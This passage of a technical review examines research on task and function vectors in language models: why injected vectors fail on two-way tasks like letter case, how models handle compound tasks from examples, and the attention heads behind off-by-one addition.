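These failures don't necessarily extend to every task with a different rule for each type of input. The earlier example combined country-to-capital with present-to-past tense, and neither rule readily applies to the other's inputs. But "make it uppercase" and "make it lowercase" both apply to every letter. If an experimenter added the vectors for these two rules and gave the model the query "B", the first vector would favor "B" and the second would favor "b". It isn't obvious what would determine which one the model outputs.

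### The vector as one averaged example

Dong and colleagues explain the failures with a simplified transformer that uses linear attention, which weights tokens directly by their similarity without first turning the similarities into proportions. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors related by an unknown matrix, $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model has to predict $Wx$ for a new query $x$. The explanation has three steps:

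1. With ordinary examples, a suitably trained attention layer weights each example's output by how similar its input is to the query. Up to a constant, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x$$

The matrix in brackets is the model's estimate of $W$.

2. If each example also contains a blank token in place of the arrow, the hidden state of that token becomes a weighted sum of the examples. It holds an averaged input $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and an averaged output $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$.

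3. When the experimenter injects this state into a prompt with only a query, the model has a single example to work with, the averaged one. Its estimate of $W$ shrinks to $\bar{y}\bar{x}^\top$.

A matrix of this form, a column vector times a row vector, has rank one. A rank-one matrix $W$ can carry out a two-way mapping between nonzero vectors $x$ and $y$, with $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

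To prove this, write $W = ab^\top$. Then

$$y = (b \cdot x)\,a \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = (b \cdot y)\,a$$

Both vectors are multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $Wy = c\,Wx$, which means $x = cy = c^2x$. Since $x$ is not zero, $c^2 = 1$ and $c$ is 1 or −1.

Both special cases are possible, because the matrix $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to itself and its negative maps $x$ to $-x$. Dong and colleagues match these cases to the two exceptions in their results, treating copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

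### The rank-one limit rules out too much

The proof is correct, but a rank-one matrix can't even convert the alphabet to uppercase. Its output for any query $x$ is $\bar{y}\,(\bar{x}\cdot x)$, which is always a multiple of $\bar{y}$, so the model can turn it into at most two different letters, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones. Yet the uppercase vector in Llama-7B scored 0.91, so the real model must be doing something other than applying a rank-one map to the query, even on tasks where the vector works.

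The two exceptions have the same problem. A rank-one matrix can copy one letter, but copying all 26 requires something close to the identity matrix $I$, which has full rank. A rank-one matrix can swap "happy" and "sad" if their vectors are exact opposites, but it can't also swap "hot" and "cold" unless all four vectors lie on the same line.

A real model may also carry a representation of the query forward and only correct it. Suppose it represents a lowercase letter as $\ell + k$ and the matching capital as $\ell - k$, where $\ell$ identifies the letter and $k$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to every $\ell$. Then

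$$(I - 2kk^\top)(\ell + k) = \ell - k \qquad \text{and} \qquad (I - 2kk^\top)(\ell - k) = \ell + k$$

The correction $-2kk^\top$ has rank one, but it switches the case of every letter, so a limit on rank alone wouldn't prevent a model from doing this task. In the simplified transformer, the part of the state that holds the answer starts empty, so there is no copy of the query to correct.

Some evidence from real models supports the first half of the account, in which the vector is a weighted sum of examples. Dong and colleagues used gradients to estimate which attention links mattered for the answer. At layer 10, each example's output token drew mainly on its own example. At layer 12, just before the best injection layer (13), the final arrow drew on the output tokens of all the examples. When they altered one example at a time, altering later examples tended to change the vector more, as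 their theory predicts for models that process text from left to right.

The evidence that later layers treat the vector as one example is weaker. In the simplified transformer, injecting a vector worked about as well as giving one example, but the test used only rank-one matrices $W$, so it couldn't reveal any difficulty with other tasks. In Llama-13B, a vector from ten examples scored 85.2% on grammar tasks, whereas one ordinary example scored 56.2%. The vector therefore isn't equivalent to an ordinary example, but the account could still be right, because an averaged example might identify the task better than a real one.

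### What the antonym exception supports

Antonyms are weak support for the rank-one account because they don't require a choice between rules. "Give the opposite" applies to both "happy" and "sad", so the model doesn't need to distinguish which side of the pair it has. Copying also applies the same rule to every input. If a vector only specifies which familiar task to perform, it should work on both words. A model also probably doesn't represent "happy" and "sad" as exact negatives, since both are adjectives for moods and share much of their meaning.

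Naming a famous person's spouse would be a better test, because the task is its own inverse but the two people are neither identical nor opposite. A task vector should fail on this task if the rank-one account is right, but should succeed if the vector identifies a familiar task and the model knows the couples.

Some evidence for this second view comes from small models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains, in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol. The results suggest that the task vectors in one such network encode how likely each known chain is, but not the transition probabilities themselves. In language models, *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han et al., 2025) describes training as producing separate representations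 of different tasks, along with procedures that depend on those representations. If the weights already contain the letter pairs, a vector only has to trigger the right procedure, which would explain how one vector can produce 26 different capital letters.

This view doesn't fully explain the failure on letter case, because "switch the case" is also a single rule. The model might not have a ready-made procedure for it, or the procedure might need information that the vector doesn't contain.

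### Why the vector may miss the input's type

One possibility is that the vector averages two incompatible instructions. About half the examples change letters to uppercase and the other half change them to lowercase, so the hidden state could lie between the two one-way vectors. As in the previous section, the model would then favor both answers, here "b" and "B". This fits the observation that the joint vector can produce the right letter but doesn't reliably choose the right case.

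The model may also have already chosen a direction when the experimenter records the vector, because the extraction prompt ends with its own query. If that query is "d", the final arrow's hidden state may encode "make it uppercase" because the model has compared "d" with the examples. Injecting that state would give the right answer for another lowercase letter but the wrong one for a capital. Dong and colleagues drew extraction and test queries independently, so their types would match about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50%.

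Sorting the existing answers by query type would help distinguish between these explanations. If the model had already chosen a direction, the vector should do well when the extraction and test queries are both lowercase or both uppercase, and badly otherwise. If the vector averages two instructions, whether the types match should make little difference.

Function vectors might behave differently, because Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts, which would mostly cancel out a choice that depends on one extraction query. Adding the vector instead of replacing the hidden state also preserves information about the new query. Nobody appears to have tested function vectors on two-way tasks.

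The missing information could also be at other tokens. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds that when a rule takes several examples to establish, injecting hidden states at the examples' answer tokens works better than injecting one task vector, even one averaged over the whole dataset. With letter case, a model that has examples in its prompt can attend to the ones that resemble the query. It can't do this when a task vector is injected into a prompt without examples.

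Tikhonov and colleagues found something similar when the rule changes from one part of the output to the next. They had Llama 3 8B turn car descriptions into records of color, city and model. A single vector injected at the arrow left the average probabilities of the required tokens almost unchanged, ranging from 0.00 to 0.55. Using hidden states from the matching points in an example's output raised them to between 0.42 and 0.93.

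Training a vector would show whether the problem lies in extraction or in using only one vector. In Yang, Cho and colleagues' tests on seven ordinary tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5%, against 37.8% for extracted task vectors and 37.3% for function vectors, so extraction can miss a much better vector. If a single trained vector switched case reliably, the problem would be extraction. Failure despite enough training data would be better evidence that one vector can't do the task.

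In the same study, Yang, Cho and colleagues also added a trained English-French vector to one that turns masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more accurately than ICL did. But both changes apply to every query in that task, so the task doesn't require selecting between them.

A more direct solution is to let the vector depend on the query. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) generates a new vector for each input. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, do this with a linear map. They run the model on a set of queries with and without examples, and fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the change in the final hidden state from the state without examples:

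$$h_{\text{with}}(x) - h_{\text{without}}(x) \approx M\,h_{\text{without}}(x)$$

The right-hand side is the task vector for a new query. The method improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods across eight classification benchmarks and five models.

In the simplified picture of letters above, the required change is $-2k$ for a lowercase letter and $+2k$ for a capital. No fixed vector can equal both, but a linear map can produce each from the query. Whether this would work for letter case in a language model is an open question. Using linear maps would also change what composition means, since the experimenter would combine maps instead of fixed vectors.

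### Injecting several vectors into few-shot prompts

Dong and colleagues tried to repair the method by using more vectors. If each vector acts as one example, several different vectors should allow a map of higher rank. They put ordinary examples in the prompt and replaced the hidden state of every arrow, including the final one. With four examples, this requires five vectors, each from a separate ten-example prompt. These are the average accuracies on the two-way tasks in Llama-13B:

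| Examples in the prompt | ICL | Vector at the final arrow only | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | n/a |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary examples. With a vector only at the final arrow, adding four examples to the prompt raises accuracy by almost 20 points. Replacing the other four arrows as well adds about two points. In Pythia-12B, the extra vectors add less than one point at every prompt length. The scores aren't broken down by task, so it is unclear whether any of the gain comes from letter case.

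The comparison with ICL also gives the vectors an advantage. With four examples in the prompt, the five vectors add information from another 50, while ICL has only the four. ICL is still improving at four examples, so more examples might close the gap. Yang, Cho and colleagues got the opposite result with eight-example prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. Extracted task vectors lowered accuracy from just under 80% to 56%, and function vectors lowered it to 75%. They injected the vectors at a fixed middle layer, whereas Dong and colleagues reported the best layer, so the two results may not conflict. Another possible explanation is that the vectors help mainly when the prompt has few examples.

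Dong and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because the model relies mostly on the final arrow, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The earlier experiment in which an injected "-ing" vector overrode past-tense examples supports this. An experimenter could test whether the variety of vectors matters by comparing the effect of injecting five copies of one vector with that of injecting five different vectors. The experimenter could also keep the two rules separate by injecting an uppercase vector at the arrows that follow lowercase letters and a lowercase vector at the arrows that follow capitals. The final arrow would keep its own state, so the model would have to choose between the rules by comparing the query with the examples.

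The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 keeps the claim about rank but renames its central conjecture from the "Linear Combination Conjecture" to "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". No independent replication of the two-way experiments seems to have appeared.

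## How models carry out compound tasks from a prompt

Suppose a model sees ten examples like "bogus → auténtico" and then completes the next one correctly. No vectors have been added, so its activations show how it handles the compound task by itself. If it represents "give the opposite" and "translate into Spanish" separately, adding the vectors for those two tasks could reproduce what it does. If it represents Spanish antonyms as a single task, the sum has to match that task's representation using parts the model doesn't normally use for it.

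### Getting both steps right and the whole answer wrong

Models often fail at a compound task even when they can do each step separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a compound task and a query, with no instructions or intermediate answers, and tested each step separately in the same way. They then measured how often a model got the compound answer wrong on queries for which it got every step right. This rate, called the compositionality gap in earlier work on GPT-3, ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

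Larger models have a smaller gap. Over four of the tasks, it fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. The gap was even smaller in models that reason before answering, at 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models are all more than a year old, so the figures probably overstate the gap in current models.

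The gap also includes both cases where a model fails to infer the compound task from the examples and cases where it infers the task but fails to carry it out. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." before the examples, the gap narrowed faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. So failure to infer the task explains a good part of the gap, at least in large models. A composed vector could in principle let a model skip that inference, which may be why the one for Last-Capital beat ICL in GPT-J.

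### Reading intermediate answers from hidden states

To see how the model gets from "bogus" to "auténtico", Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden state after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks all tokens at each depth. They scored each candidate word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top word, 1/2 for the second, and so on. If the model computes the antonym first, "authentic" should rise in the ranking in the middle layers, and "auténtico" should then overtake it.

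In the 3B model, this happens for nearly every word in the antonym-Spanish task. But when the model goes from a film to its director's birth year, such as from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the director almost never shows up at any layer, even when the final answer is correct. Most results across all tasks fall into one of these two groups, with the best reciprocal rank of an intermediate answer either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of cases.

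Whether a model shows an intermediate answer is only weakly related to whether its final answer is correct. Across tasks, showing one explains only 22% of the variance in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$), and intermediate answers also appear in many cases where the final answer is wrong.

A much better predictor is whether a fixed offset leads from the query to the answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted an offset $b$ on 100 examples so that

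$$u(y) \approx e(x) + b$$

where $e(x)$ is the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens of the query, and $u(y)$ is the vector that the output step uses for the first token of the answer. They then measured the fit on the remaining examples by cosine similarity. The better the offset fits, the less often the intermediate answer appears ($r^2 = 0.65$). Four other models gave similar results. The interpretation is that pretraining has turned some compound tasks into direct mappings, and the model works through the steps only where it lacks one.

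This fits the earlier argument that no fixed offset can turn words into their antonyms. That argument extends to Spanish antonyms if the Spanish words are arranged like the English ones, but it doesn't apply to films and years.

The correlation is less conclusive than it looks, though, because it is based on 12 tasks, three of which are antonym translations that probably behave alike. Birth years also resemble one another, especially since only the first token counts, which for "1942" in Llama 3 is probably "194". An offset to the middle of the cluster of years could score well without identifying anyone's birth year. A good fit may therefore reflect how similar the answers are more than how the model finds them.

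The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer. The first token of "Martin Scorsese" is presumably "Martin", and a model could represent the director without tending to output "Martin" next. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoding method and found broadly the same two patterns, but the correlation with the offset's fit dropped to $r^2 = 0.30$.

### What an intermediate answer says about a sum

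An intermediate answer in the middle layers is good evidence that the model computes in two steps, but it doesn't show that the model has added two task vectors. A single representation of "Spanish antonym" could trigger both steps. Similarly, a missing intermediate answer doesn't mean that a composed vector must fail. Even if the birth-year task is a single lookup, the sum of its two component vectors might be close enough to the right representation to trigger it.

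In a causal test that comes closer to the question, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the hidden state where an intermediate answer was most visible in one task and inserted it into another task with the same first step but a different second step. For example, suppose the state comes from a prompt for the German antonym of "hot", and the receiving prompt is for the Spanish antonym of "bogus". If the state contains "cold" and the model uses it, "frío" should become more likely, although neither prompt alone would produce it.

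On average, the score of the equivalent of "frío" rose by 0.20 on the paper's scale, so later layers can apply a different second step to a transplanted intermediate answer. The score of the equivalent of "kalt", the German answer, rose by 0.24. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the state contained either that answer or a function vector for translating into German. In the second case, one hidden state would hold both the intermediate answer and the instruction for the next step, which is roughly what a summed vector requires. But the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, so the transplant was much better at removing the right answer than at producing a new one.

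A more direct test would inject the sum of an antonym vector and a Spanish vector, then apply the logit lens. If "authentic" appeared before "auténtico", the sum would be starting the same kind of computation as the examples do. If "auténtico" appeared alone, or with "falso" (the translation of "bogus"), the two vectors would more likely be acting on the output separately.

### The two steps may enter at different depths

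Yang and colleagues, whose compound vectors triggered antonyms more reliably than capitalization, also studied at which layers a model learns each step of a task from the examples. They blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards, and varied that layer. The model can't learn the task at all if the block starts at the first layer, but it answers normally if the block starts near the end.

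For tasks like "fast → Slow", the model often answers "slow" when the block starts in between. It has apparently learned from the examples to give an antonym, but not yet to capitalize it. Yang and colleagues found this pattern across 15 compound tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

A sum adds both instructions at the same layer. If the capitalization instruction normally arrives after the antonym has started to form, adding it earlier may do little or make it act on the wrong word. That would be another reason to inject the two vectors at different layers, besides those given in the discussion of order.

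However, a model would also output "slow" if it had picked up the whole task only weakly, because words are lowercase by default. The same is true of an English antonym when the task asks for Spanish. The pattern is therefore consistent with two separate instructions, but it could also occur without them.

### Separate parts of the input and steps in sequence

A prompt can also contain examples of each simple task but none of the compound task. This is the closest prompt equivalent of a composed vector, while a prompt with compound examples corresponds to an extracted vector. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) compared the two kinds of prompt on a set of small word and number tasks.

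They distinguish two ways of combining tasks. In the first, each task applies to its own part of the input. If the examples show that words become uppercase and numbers go up by one, then "684 cat" should become "685 CAT". In the second, one task applies to the result of the other. If an asterisk means "capitalize" and brackets mean "swap", then "( * bell * ford )" should become "FORD BELL". These are the accuracies for Llama 2 70B, with ten examples in the prompt:

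| Compound task | Combination | First task alone | Second task alone | Compound task, simple examples | Compound task, compound examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize; add one | Separate parts | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Past tense; add one | Separate parts | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Past tense; swap | In sequence | 99% | 100% | 62% | 98% |
| Capitalize; add two number words | In sequence | 99% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
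| Capitalize; swap | In sequence | 100% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Opposite; swap | In sequence | 65% | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Remainder; add two numbers and one | In sequence | 43% | 90% | 1% | 12% |

When the prompt contains only simple examples, the model does much better if the tasks apply to separate parts of the input than if they must be carried out in sequence. Smaller models mostly show the same difference, and larger models don't reliably do better on sequential tasks.

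Capitalizing and swapping is the clearest failure. The model does each task perfectly, and the compound task too when it sees examples of it, but it gets only 37% right when it has to combine the tasks itself. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the model is weak on some of the steps. If it gets the opposite of one word right 65% of the time, it should get two right about 42% of the time. The 37% with compound examples is close to that, so combining the tasks seems to add little difficulty there. The 0% with simple examples is too low to be explained by errors on single words.

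The difference between the two kinds of combination may come partly from the difficulty of reading the notation. A query like "684 cat" contains nothing new, whereas "( * bell * ford )" combines two invented notations that the examples only show separately. Capitalizing and swapping give the same result in either order, so the failure can't be due to the order of the steps.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified one-layer model, in which composition works if the two tasks use separate parts of the input's representation. A sum of vectors had to meet a similar condition to apply one rule to countries and another to verbs. But the model here writes "685" and "CAT" one after the other, so it can apply one task at a time. The score for separate parts is therefore weak evidence that two vectors could jointly produce a single token.

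### When simple examples get in the way

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* extends the same test suite to prompts that mix examples of both simple tasks with a few of the compound task. In one of its nine compound tasks, an asterisk means "give the opposites" and a hash means "swap", so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The other eight combine operations such as forming the past tense, capitalizing and adding one. The study tested 12 models, from the original Llama 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, and shuffled the examples in each prompt.

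More examples of the compound task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered accuracy. When the number of simple-task examples rose from 2 to 30 per task, the average accuracy of Llama 13B dropped by 7.5%. If models used these examples to learn the two components, extra examples should have helped, or at least not lowered accuracy.

The wrong answers suggest that models instead match the query to one of the three kinds of example and then do only that task. With more opposites examples, models more often gave "Poor Proud", which is right for opposites alone, and less often gave the swapped or the compound answer. The matching relies largely on the symbols. When the compound examples and the query used a symbol that didn't appear in the simple examples, the number of simple examples made little difference.

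This is close to the mixture of answers that Xiong and colleagues got by averaging task vectors. Extra simple examples probably move the prompt's task vector towards such an average, and the drop in accuracy suggests that the average isn't a good vector for the compound task. The drop is weaker evidence about a full-strength sum. The symbols also let a model choose between examples, which an injected vector doesn't.

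Showing the intermediate step doesn't reliably fix the problem. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the compound task, showing the step raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 77.2% to 92.2% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 80.8% to 77.6%. One model correctly turned "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect" but then gave "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". In the second step, it had applied both tasks again instead of only swapping the words.

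Marking which step each simple example belongs to helped more consistently. An opposites example then appears as the first step of a compound example whose last step is missing, and a swap example as the second step of one whose first is missing. This raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B to 87.2%, and 11 of the 12 models did better than without written-out steps. Simply labelling each example as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" also raised average accuracy, but extra simple examples still did harm. These models evidently have most of the skills they need but lack information about where each skill belongs, which a plain sum of two vectors doesn't contain either.

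### Off-by-one addition

The most detailed study of how a model internally carries out a two-step task uses deliberately wrong arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The pattern is to add the numbers and then add one, so the answer is "7". All six models tested could do this to some extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

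To find the attention heads responsible for the extra step, Ye and colleagues compared two runs of Gemma 2 9B, one on this prompt and one on ordinary addition. Let $D$ be the score of "6" minus the score of "7", so that $D$ is high when the model adds normally. They replaced one head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run, and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final output or another head. Apart from its sign, their measure is the share of the extra step that this undoes:

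$$\frac{D_{\text{replaced}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}{D_{\text{ordinary}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}$$

A value of 100% would mean that the model had gone back to ordinary addition. The largest effect they describe for a single head is 27%. By tracing which heads feed into which, they arrived at three groups:

1. At the answer in each example, some heads look back to the equals sign before it. There the model has already prepared to say "2", so these heads can register that the prompt says "3".
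2. At the final equals sign, six other heads read this information from the examples and write "add one" into the hidden state. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
3. Four heads in the last layers seem to weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one.

The model needs the six function induction heads to do off-by-one addition. With 16 examples, it scored 86%. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with those from ordinary addition, it scored 0% and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The three groups together reproduce only 78.4% of the shift in $D$, which still leaves "6" slightly ahead of "7" on average.

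In another experiment, very similar to injecting a function vector, Ye and colleagues added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only requires the model to copy a digit, such as "2=2, 3=". Together, the outputs promoted "4". The heads produce "add one" only in combination. One promotes the next digit, another promotes all larger digits, and others suppress the digit itself or the one before it.

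This is some of the best evidence that a model represents the second step of a compound task separately from the first. The outputs come from a task whose first step is addition, but they also work when the first step is copying. The prompt supplies one component and the vector supplies the other, so the result is a kind of composition, though not a sum of two extracted vectors.

### Whether the extra step transfers

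The same heads matter in other tasks that involve a shift. Ye and colleagues tested adding two instead of one, answering multiple-choice questions with the next letter ("C" when the right option is B), moving a letter two places along the alphabet, and adding in base 8. Replacing the six heads' outputs clearly lowered accuracy in all four tasks and moved the model back towards the ordinary task. Accuracy on the two letter tasks was still 12% and 36%, but it fell to about zero when they also replaced the outputs of the three weaker heads.

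Two tasks can use the same head without using the same vector, because the head could write "next number" in one task and "next letter" in the other, in unrelated directions. Ye and colleagues found that some heads' outputs change with the size of the shift, so what a head writes isn't fixed. A stricter test would take the heads' outputs from a prompt that shifts letters by one and add them while the model processes an ordinary addition prompt. If "3+3=" then gave "7", the model would have a "one further" vector that doesn't depend on what is being shifted.

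Base-8 addition shows a limit of this mechanism. The sum of 25 and 16 is 43 in base 8 and 41 in base 10, so the model has to add two to the base-10 answer, but only when the digits carry. In 100 problems of this kind, Gemma 2 made the right adjustment in 14 and left the base-10 answer unchanged in 83. It can learn a shift from examples much more easily than a rule about when to apply it. Task vectors for switching letter case also failed on this kind of conditional rule.

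In Llama 2 7B, the ten strongest function-vector heads from Todd and colleagues lie in layers 9 to 16, while the function induction heads lie in layers 29 to 31. A function vector built from the usual heads would therefore leave out the outputs that carry the extra step. Ye and colleagues suggest that the function induction heads do a similar job to the function-vector heads, but only when a task has a late second step.

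The lack of overlap is partly due to Todd and colleagues ranking heads by their average effect over many single-step tasks. A head that matters only for shifts would rank low even if it worked the same way. Llama 2 7B is also a poor model for the comparison, since it gets only 6% of single-digit off-by-one problems right, and its function induction heads push it closer to adding two than one. Repeating the head search on Llama 3 8B, but ranking heads by their effect on two-step tasks, would show whether the usual procedure misses the second step. If it does, an experimenter could add the late heads' average outputs at their own layers instead of injecting everything at one early layer.
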